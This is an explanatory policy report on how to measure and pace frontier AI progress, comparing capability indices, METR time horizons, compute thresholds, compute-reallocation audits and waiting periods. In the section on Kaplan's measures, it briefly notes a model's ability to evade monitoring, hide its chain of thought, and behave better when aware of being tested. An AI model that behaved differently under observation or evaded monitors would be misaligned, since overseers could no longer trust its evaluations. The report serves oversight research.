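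GPT-5 has no range because Epoch AI fixes its score at 150. The other ranges describe uncertainty about a model's distance from the two models with fixed scores, so a model very similar to GPT-5 will tend to have a narrow range. GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5, and its range still includes 150, so the scores don't rule out the possibility that OpenAI made no progress between the two, although few people who used both would believe that.

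ECI scores can also change after publication. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can slightly change the scores of others, and it says it may revisit the two fixed points. This is sensible for research but awkward for a legal limit, because a developer could comply in March and be over the limit in June without having changed anything. A regulator could avoid this by freezing the data for a year at a time, but it would then be knowingly using outdated figures.

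Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that the spacing comes from the modeling assumptions, as it does with IQ.

### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's program and introduced the result, AECI, when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, according to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. AECI applies the same formula to different data. A companion summary, *Epoch AI*, reports that it draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. A developer with private tests can write new ones when the old ones become too easy and can keep the questions out of training data.

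But few models have been run on both the internal and the public tests. In the example above, M was the only link between A and B, so anything unusual about M affected the comparison. AECI has the same weakness on a larger scale, so its scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores.

For older models, the two scales nonetheless agree quite well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both. GPT-4.5 scores 137 on AECI and 137.2 on ECI in Epoch AI's table from the end of 2025, and o1 scores 142.5 and 142.3. The gap is larger for o3, which scores 149 on AECI and 146.8 on ECI. Between o1 and o3, OpenAI therefore gained 6.5 points on AECI but 4.5 on ECI. If a rule had limited growth to 5 points over those four months, OpenAI would have exceeded the limit on AECI but not on ECI.

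This question matters more for the 2026 scores. 机器之心 gives Anthropic's unreleased models AECI scores of 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. The gain of 10.5 points in three months would take about ten months at the pace Ho and colleagues measured for the whole frontier. It may reflect a real acceleration, but it may also partly reflect a difference in scale, if an AECI point now represents less ability than an ECI point.

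Comparisons between companies also depend on the settings used in testing. Anthropic tested its own models with the best settings it had found internally, and OpenAI's models with the settings available to the public. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Better settings for GPT-6.2 Astra might close that three-point gap, so the scores do not show which model is stronger.

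### Measuring ability in human working time

METR's time horizon is the main alternative. It also uses a logistic curve, but it measures the difficulty of each task by how long the task takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a piece of financial software takes eight hours.

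METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they could, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. The original study used more than 800 human attempts that lasted 2,529 hours in total. AI agents then attempted the same tasks several times each. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. This can be written as

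chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the time a person needs, β is how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. It has a 77% chance of success on a task that takes a person 30 minutes and a 23% chance on one that takes eight hours. Its chance is 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes. These figures are invented, but Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. When they published, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

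Timing people on tasks gives the scale a reference point outside AI. An ECI score depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data, while the time a task takes people doesn't change when new models appear. METR can add a task by timing people on it. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, and the new estimates generally fell within the ranges it had already published.

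People outside the field also understand the unit. An ECI of 160 means nothing by itself, but a legislator can have an opinion about whether developers should wait before building a model that completes week-long projects half the time, and can ask what sort of projects METR means. A permitted rate would be equally easy to state, for instance as one doubling a year. ECI gains can be partly understood in the same terms, because when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

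People can also easily misunderstand the unit, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* devotes much of its space to correcting misreadings. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon does not carry over to other work either, because METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

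Even the time a person needs for a task depends on who does it. METR's professionals were new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on a small set of problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes such a contractor eight hours might take one of those staff about half an hour to an hour and a half.

This is a serious problem for a cap, because an eight-hour limit could describe very different abilities depending on whom METR timed. It is a smaller problem for a rate limit, because the doubling time remains correct if every horizon is too long by the same factor. Errors that differ between models would still distort the doubling time, and METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone often shifts a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. The present tasks are also too short for the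 strongest models, and METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues now also report their own capability index, MCI.

Ho and colleagues used time horizons to check their combined score. They fitted a line between the score and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models for which METR had results, then tested it on the rest. The combined score explained 85% of the variation, while the typical individual benchmark with enough data to test explained 62%. This is good evidence that the two methods track something in common over several years, but weaker evidence that they would agree about one developer's latest release, because both measures have risen steeply since 2019 and any two such series will be strongly correlated.

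### Kaplan's list of measures

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that, in addition to loss, Kaplan would track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI speeds up AI research. 机器之心 adds that the measure of research speedup would include how much of the research still involves a person.

The capability score is meant to capture gains that loss misses, especially those from RL. It does not measure whether a model will misuse its abilities, and a more capable model can be less inclined to do so. Kaplan compared four recent Claude models on an automated audit for misaligned behavior, in which lower scores are better. Scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so behavior improved as the underlying pretrained models got larger and stronger. However, Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness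 that it was being tested, which may partly explain its better behavior.

That possibility is a good reason to measure evasion separately. If a model can hide what it is doing, developers can put less trust in every other safety test. Kaplan accepts Pachocki's point that better pretraining can make monitoring harder, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked. But he expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. If so, the important quantity is the difference between a model's ability to hide and its monitor's ability to detect, which a developer could reduce without slowing capability growth. This measure is also the closest to the milestones in Pachocki's proposal.

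The third measure covers how future models are developed. If AI is doing more of the research, the next gain may come sooner than past scores suggest, and signs of this would appear in how a company works before they appeared in a finished model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people can oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute.

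AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up progress, though. If AI writes nearly all of a company's code but researchers still wait weeks for each large experiment, progress may hardly accelerate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which assessed the speed-up from inside the company, reports that much of the evidence METR had to withhold from publication was open to several interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Of the three measures, the speed-up bears most directly on runaway progress, but it has the least settled method.

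As the two Chinese reports describe it, the proposal is a list of things to track, with no weights and no rule for combining them. The choice of rule could determine whether a model is stopped. Suppose a new model gains 8 points on AECI, evades its monitor no more often than its predecessor did, and speeds up research slightly. It might be stopped if exceeding the limit on any one measure were enough, but it would be allowed if it had to exceed the limits on all of them. Under the second rule, a developer could also avoid being stopped by keeping one measure low.

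Acting on any one measure is more cautious, but it produces more false alarms. If each of three measures wrongly flags a compliant developer 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will do so about 14% of the time. A weighted total would avoid this all-or-nothing choice, but someone would have to decide how many points of capability a given improvement in monitoring is worth. It would also count some progress twice, since a more capable model usually speeds up research more.

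Kaplan links the measures to Amodei's waiting period, which would give outside evaluators time to test a new model. For this purpose, the evaluators would not have to combine the measures into one number. They could look at each measure separately and ask for a longer wait if any looked bad. But the decision would then rest on their judgment, and the rule would no longer hold progress to a stated rate.

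## The case for limiting compute and waiting times instead

A regulator can limit what goes into building a model without scoring the model. Computing operations and days can both be counted, and a day means the same thing at every company and in every year. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Lawmakers first focused on the compute used to train a single model. Newer proposals would limit the compute a company uses for all its capability research, or make it wait before using a new model in that research.

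### Thresholds on training compute

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not yet observed in existing ones. A law triggered only when tests reveal such abilities may therefore take effect too late. Training compute can serve as an earlier trigger, because developers plan how much they will use before a run begins. Large runs are also hard to hide, because they need thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies make.

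An auditor can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. Starting from the model, the usual approximation is

training compute = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that work on each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Each parameter takes about two operations to process a token and about four more to learn from it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters per token and saw about 60 tokens for each of them, or 27 trillion in all. That gives 6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³), or about 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

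Starting from the hardware, the auditor multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the running time. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, 25,000 H100s perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and would finish the same run in about 12 weeks. The auditor also has to know which number format the developer used, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

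Developers know all these quantities, but outsiders mostly don't. Nesov first guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the same models, about four times his later estimate, and lowered it only after Anthropic published an upper bound.

The two best-known compute thresholds impose duties on developers but don't prohibit training. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and RL as well as the original training run. A developer that releases a model above this threshold must publish a report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers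 with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes RL, as does the compute count in California's SB 53. One of the world's strongest models can therefore fall below California's threshold. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers many of these Claude models, though Anthropic says that in many cases its models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶.

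backslashN called the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster might now be enough. Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, he reasoned, a rival would still need 10²⁶ to match it. How long that protection lasts depends on how fast methods improve.

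### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They first measured how much capability rises with compute by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units on their scale when compute increased by a factor of e (about 2.72). They then found that among frontier models, capability at a fixed amount of compute was rising by 0.297 units a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, so a year of progress raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

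At that pace, the compute needed for a given capability halves about every four and a half months and falls tenfold in about 15 months. By December 2026, 14 months after SB 53 was signed into law, a developer could use about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the signing. But the estimate is very uncertain. LLaMA 2 alone implies a fourfold gain a year, LLaMA 3.1 alone implies a twentyfold gain, and the plausible range across the three families runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The table shows how much compute would match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

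| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² |

A group with 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. After a year of sixfold gains, it could match the result in about three months.

A legislature could lower its threshold every year to keep up, but the table shows how little guidance it has on how far to lower it. A falling threshold would also cover more and more developers, many of them far from the frontier. One threshold can't both cover a particular dangerous ability and single out the strongest models for long, because the first requires lowering it as methods improve and the second may require raising it as companies train larger models.

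Developers can also move compute out of the training run that the law counts. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", as Meta's smaller Llama 4 models did. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that current policies typically count only the student's training, although the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn.

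### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

Limiting compute earlier, at the research stage, would slow the algorithmic progress that makes training thresholds obsolete. Kaplan wrote that this progress has dominated recent growth in capability, but that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips.

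How much a compute cap would slow algorithmic innovation is disputed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to have a dramatic effect. But he also found that, among innovations that took significant resources, the compute required was doubling every year, so a cap with little effect on today's innovations could still slow later ones considerably.

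The most detailed plan is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy. Under the plan, companies would publish how they divide their compute, let an auditor check the figures, and then move compute away from capability research.

The company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record who owns it, which chips it used and for how long, its code and data, and any AI agents that it started or that started it. The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would estimate the number of idle chips separately, since it could otherwise report busy chips as idle.

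The company would publish the resulting shares, its method and its estimated error, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had not counted as capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute used by such projects were really for capability work, the sample would include at least one capability project about 96% of the time, but only 45% of the time if the true figure were 2%. Someone would still have to recognize the project as capability work from the company's own description.

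The blog version of the plan (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates the reallocation with these figures:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research without significant capability effects | 4% | 11% |
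| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability work falls from 66% of compute to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company could earn more while slowing down.

Dean and Larsen do not think that logging and disclosure alone could verify a slowdown, because companies under a cap would have strong reasons to cheat. With further safeguards, they argue, auditors could hold the error to about 6% even against a company trying to mislead them, though this figure is an estimate and does not come from an actual audit. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reports using 20% for capability work could be using 26%, nearly a third more than it admits. Auditors could still detect a failure to cut from 66% to 20%, but they would find it hard to prove small breaches of a 20% cap.

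### Separating capability work from other work

Much safety research also makes models more capable. A tool that catches a model cheating on its training tasks makes the model safer, but it also makes the reward used in RL more accurate. Developers can use a new test of hacking ability to identify a dangerous model, or to train the next one.

Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. They concede that they cannot define the boundary precisely, but think this does little harm as long as no company can make large capability gains with compute it has labeled as something else. Their strict rule makes relabeling harder, but some useful safety projects would have to compete for the capped share of compute. A looser rule would protect those projects, but it would also give every capability team a reason to describe its work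 as safety.

The boundary also matters when a developer's research is done through customers or competitors. Lifland notes that a developer's model could do AI research for a customer whose results get back to the developer, or that a developer could use a competitor's model for its research. Both would appear in the logs as ordinary sales, or not at all.

Even an honest division of compute leaves open which uses should be cut to make room for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a company that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't delay new capabilities, as moving it from capability research would. In Gan's simulations, taking it from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% under pessimistic assumptions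 and from 25% to 14% under milder ones. These results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. If Gan is right, most of the safety gain is available without slowing progress. But the result depends on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured.

### Anthropic's published measures

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing the kind of figures such a plan would need. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that about 6% of the company's research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. The share was 12% in research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. In Dean and Larsen's starting example, research without capability effects also uses about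 6% of research compute (4 out of 68). Their reallocation would raise that share to 37%.

Anthropic also measured how much of its research AI performs. As of August, Claude led 26% of AI research and development at the company, up from 1% in March, and AI collaborated with people on more than 90%. AI did not work fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents worked on the main internal platform at any one time. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and automatic screening blocked about one in 47,000.

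Which input to limit depends on what is speeding up AI development. METR assessed that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. He argues that the true share is under half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute for experiments, and that extra compute explains much of the acceleration. If he is right, capping research compute would be an effective way to slow development, but if AI labor matters more, it makes more sense to restrict which models may do research.

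### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts which models may do research. Amodei's outline for legislation would bar developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period lasts 14 days. Amodei opposes a pause in development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A waiting period lets training and sales continue.

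Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if Claude is six generations from a level at which nobody could stop it, six waits would gain 84 days. He calls even this optimistic, since it assumes no progress happens during the waits.

In practice, a developer would continue its research with the previous model during the wait, and lose only the extra help the new one would have given. Two invented speed-ups illustrate the size of that loss. If the new model made research 20% faster, the work done in a 14-day wait would have taken 11.7 days with it. Each wait would therefore delay the company by 2.3 days, and six waits would delay it by two weeks. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a single wait would delay the company by seven days. A waiting period therefore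 slows a company most when each model greatly accelerates work on the next, which is the situation Amodei wants to prevent.

In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delays in reaching two milestones: an AI that fully automates AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Rule | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
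|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model, however small.

Amodei's version would cover only new models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release ten models, each slightly better than the last, and claim that none of them was a significant advance. To answer that claim, an agency would need to set a minimum gain and a rule for which earlier model to measure it from. It would have trouble proving a gain of two or three points on ECI, because the published ranges for recent models are several points wide.

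Anthropic's pledge covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", but the frontier could be either the best model anywhere or the company's own best model. Under the first reading, a company just behind the leader could make large gains and never have to wait. Under the second, each company needs to compare only its own models, but it still has to decide how to treat a model that is better at coding and worse at biology than its previous best.

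It can also be unclear when the waiting period starts. Nesov infers from the published loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic each probably keep pretraining the same model and release successive versions of it. Training such a model has no single end date, so a company could choose a convenient one. The age-based rule that elifland and romeo describe avoids ranking models by capability, but it also needs a completion date and a rule for whether further training makes an old model new.

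A waiting period also needs much of the same auditing as a compute cap. Lifland points out that an auditor has to confirm that none of the company's internal jobs runs the restricted model and that the company has no chips the auditor can't see.

### What builds up while a limit is in force

A limit on one input to AI progress usually leaves others free to grow. The unused progress is called an overhang, and it can cause a sudden jump in capability if somebody lifts or breaks the limit. Larsen and colleagues compared the overhang that would accumulate under different rules.

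If a rule limits training runs or capability but not research, better methods accumulate. After a year in which methods improved sixfold, the first new model would gain the whole improvement at once, worth about 0.3 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, or roughly 7 ECI points. Methods can also leak or be stolen, and then they speed up developers outside the limit. This accumulation also explains why a short delay to training achieves so little on its own. Lifland estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

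Under a cap on research compute, companies discover methods more slowly and accumulate chips instead. A company that had cut capability research from 66% to 20% of its compute could reverse the cut overnight and have 3.3 times as much compute for that research. Nobody can steal chips by copying a file, but the buildup is still a serious risk if a company suddenly abandons the cap, because the chips are already installed and running.

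Under a waiting period, the overhang consists of finished models that the company may not yet use for research. Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026 scored 4.5 AECI points above the one from September. A 60-day wait would have kept the November model out of research until January, when researchers would have gained the whole improvement in one day. The length of the wait limits this overhang, but a company that broke the rule could use the finished models immediately.

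Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. The overhang may never matter if the limit lasts or regulators lift it gradually. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives another reason to doubt that all the delayed progress will happen at once. Progress in AI attracts investment and talent and generates revenue, so a slowdown may reduce the resources available for catching up. That argument is weaker for compute reallocation, which would give customers much more compute and could increase revenue.

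elifland and romeo think compute caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would combine them if politics allowed. The cap would slow research at once, while the wait would have longer-term benefits.

### The growth rate that remains unknown

A cap on the share of compute a company uses for research also restricts research less as the company grows. Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If its compute grows as fast as its spending, research compute would return to its old level about ten months after a cut from 66% to 20%. The company would still have less research compute than it would without the cap, but the cap would delay the growth of that compute without reducing its rate. A 15% cap would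 cause a delay of about 13 months, close to Larsen and Dean's rough estimate that such a cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on the total amount of research compute, which would not loosen as companies buy more chips. But even a fixed amount of compute does not produce a fixed amount of progress. In a formula that Tadepalli takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt,

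software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Cutting research compute to 30% of its former level, as in Dean and Larsen's example, would slow software progress to 58% of its former speed if labor stayed the same. If AI agents running on the same capped chips did all the labor, labor would also fall to 30%, and so would progress. Claude leads about a quarter of the work at Anthropic, so the actual figure is presumably between 30% and 58%, and it will fall as agents take over more of the work.

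The starting speed is even less certain. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stayed fixed, better methods would still add between 0.1 and 0.5 units of capability a year, or about 2 to 12 ECI points. If that progress slowed to between 30% and 58% of its former speed, the gain would be between less than one point and about seven points a year. A regulator could therefore know exactly how much compute a company used and still have little idea how fast its models would improve. To find out whether a cap was too loose or needlessly strict, the regulator would have to measure the models' capability. Lifland wants compute audits as the foundation of almost any pacing rule, but he also calls capability measurements highly desirable for all such rules.

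## The case that general capability has no true scale

To check whether a compute cap was slowing progress by the intended amount, a regulator would have to know how far apart two models are in capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nobody can measure this. Tests can show that one model is more capable than another, but the size of the gap depends on choices people made when building the scale. This is a serious objection to a rate limit because a rate is a difference in capability divided by time, so asking whether progress has doubled means taking the ratio of two differences.

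### Order, distance and proportion

Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale. They show who was faster but not by how much. The winner may have beaten the runner-up by a tenth of a second, and the runner-up may have beaten the next person by a minute. Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal amounts. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as warming from 20 to 30, and in Fahrenheit both are increases of 18 degrees. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero is only the freezing point of water. Weight is a ratio scale, on which zero means no weight, so 20 kilograms is twice as heavy as 10.

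A cap needs only an ordinal scale, a limit in points per year needs an interval scale, and a limit in percent per year needs a ratio scale. ECI is not a ratio scale. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ECI (150 against 130) but 46% higher on the scale Ho and colleagues first used (2.65 against 1.81), although the gap in capability is the same.

Applying an increasing function to every score on a scale leaves all rankings unchanged but can change the apparent pace of progress. The table shows a hypothetical frontier that gains 13 ECI points a year, about the pace Ho and colleagues measured. The time horizons come from their fitted formula, horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58) minutes, where C is ability on their original scale. The last column gives the expected score on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.08.

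| Year | ECI | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 8 minutes | 50% |
| 1 | 143 | 1 hour | 74% |
| 2 | 156 | 7.6 hours | 89% |
| 3 | 169 | 57 hours | 96% |

Progress is steady when measured in ECI points, accelerates when measured in hours of time horizon, and slows down when measured in benchmark score. Counting doublings of the time horizon instead of hours makes it steady again, at about 2.9 doublings a year. The test results don't show whether hours or doublings are the right unit.

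A cap avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the models, not the distances between them. In the table, a limit at ECI 150 would stop the same models as a limit at three hours or at a benchmark score of 83%. But real measures do not always agree even on order. As Kaplan showed, GPT-4.5 is ahead of o3 on pretraining loss and behind it on AECI. A regulator therefore still has to choose which order to use.

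### Where an index gets its spacing

IQ testers traditionally rank people by raw score, then assign numbers so that the results follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the testers spaced the ranks that way.

Item response models such as ECI use the logistic curve to set the distances between capability scores. On that curve, rises from 27% to 50%, from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% on a benchmark are three equal steps. Statisticians also use a lopsided S-curve called the complementary log-log, on which the same rises measure 0.79, 0.64 and 0.48 units. A series of models that made these gains at regular intervals would show steady progress on the logistic curve but a slowdown on the complementary log-log.

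Lewis considers this a minor problem for the long history of AI, because ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, and a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of scores. The problem matters more for a rate limit, which would apply to the gap between one release and the next, because the choice of curve can change such small gaps even when the long trend looks the same.

Other technical choices affect the spacing. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced the version that now produces ECI's uncertainty ranges. Soon afterwards, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out that this version depends on how perfect scores are handled. The logistic formula gives a model with a perfect score infinite ability, so the statistician has to substitute a slightly lower score. On a benchmark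 with a slope of 0.21, substituting 99% puts the model 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and substituting 99.9% puts it 33 points above. Results on other benchmarks dilute the effect, but the regulator's choice of figure would still matter to a developer close to a legal limit.

Statisticians can give the spacing a firmer meaning by building a test on which all tasks have the same slope, because each extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. Lewis accepts this but replies that the result measures success at answering the questions, which may not rise at the same rate as the ability people care about. We can measure a footballer's sprint speed exactly, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Epoch AI describes ECI as linear but likewise warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points,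 and for a regulator those things include the risks.

### Loss, head-to-head ratings and working time

Pretraining loss has exact units and needs no logistic curve. Lewis compares it to human measures such as reaction time and vocabulary, which also have exact units but are only loosely related to intelligence. Learning 1,000 words is a large step for someone who knows 2,000 and a small one for someone who knows 30,000. Similarly, a 0.05 fall in loss is an exact reduction in prediction error, but how much capability it adds is unknown.

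Head-to-head ratings, such as the Elo ratings of chess players, predict who will win. The strengths underlying these ratings form a true ratio scale, on which doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any given opponent. This works for chess because being good at chess largely means winning games, but most work is not a contest. If one student gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first student's odds of answering correctly are 2.25 times the second's (3:2 against 2:3), but it would be odd to say that the first student is 2.25 times as good at maths.

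The best reply to the sceptics is to tie the scale to something outside AI. METR's time horizon uses human working time, which has a true zero and equal units. But Lewis points out that if hours measured capability, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would count as more progress than all earlier AI development. The horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, and that gain of 426 minutes is larger than the 293 reached before it. Counting doublings avoids this problem but assumes that every doubling is an equal gain in capability.

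METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Their two models let the data determine the shape of the relationship, and predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 accuracy measures. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

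A rule that allowed one doubling a year would restrain a developer more in the flat stretch than outside it, because a doubling there takes only a small gain in ability. The leading models passed that stretch long ago, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for longer tasks. A regulator would find out about a new flat or steep stretch only after testing models on those tasks.

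Measuring capability in working time still allows one kind of rate limit. If legislators care about how long a software project AI can complete, they can limit the growth of that length directly, without treating hours as a measure of anything else. But they could not assume that the same limit would hold back AI in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that other researchers found the same across a broad range of economically useful work.

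### Tests that change with the models

Benchmark authors write tests that current models partly fail. Lewis argues that this can distort the scale. If new tests cover the skills that the newest models are best at, their lead over older models on the index will grow, even if overall progress has not sped up.

He thinks this may have happened in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year around April, and METR's time horizons also began to grow faster that year. Many new benchmarks on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared during the same period, just as developers were starting to train models to reason. Lewis calculates that the slopes of benchmarks released from 2024 onward are about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. METR's tasks also change in type, from very short software actions to longer tasks, and its scores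 begin to rise faster at about the point where the two types meet. The agreement between the two measures therefore may not confirm that progress sped up. WeirdML, a single benchmark whose mix of tasks does not change in this way, shows no acceleration.

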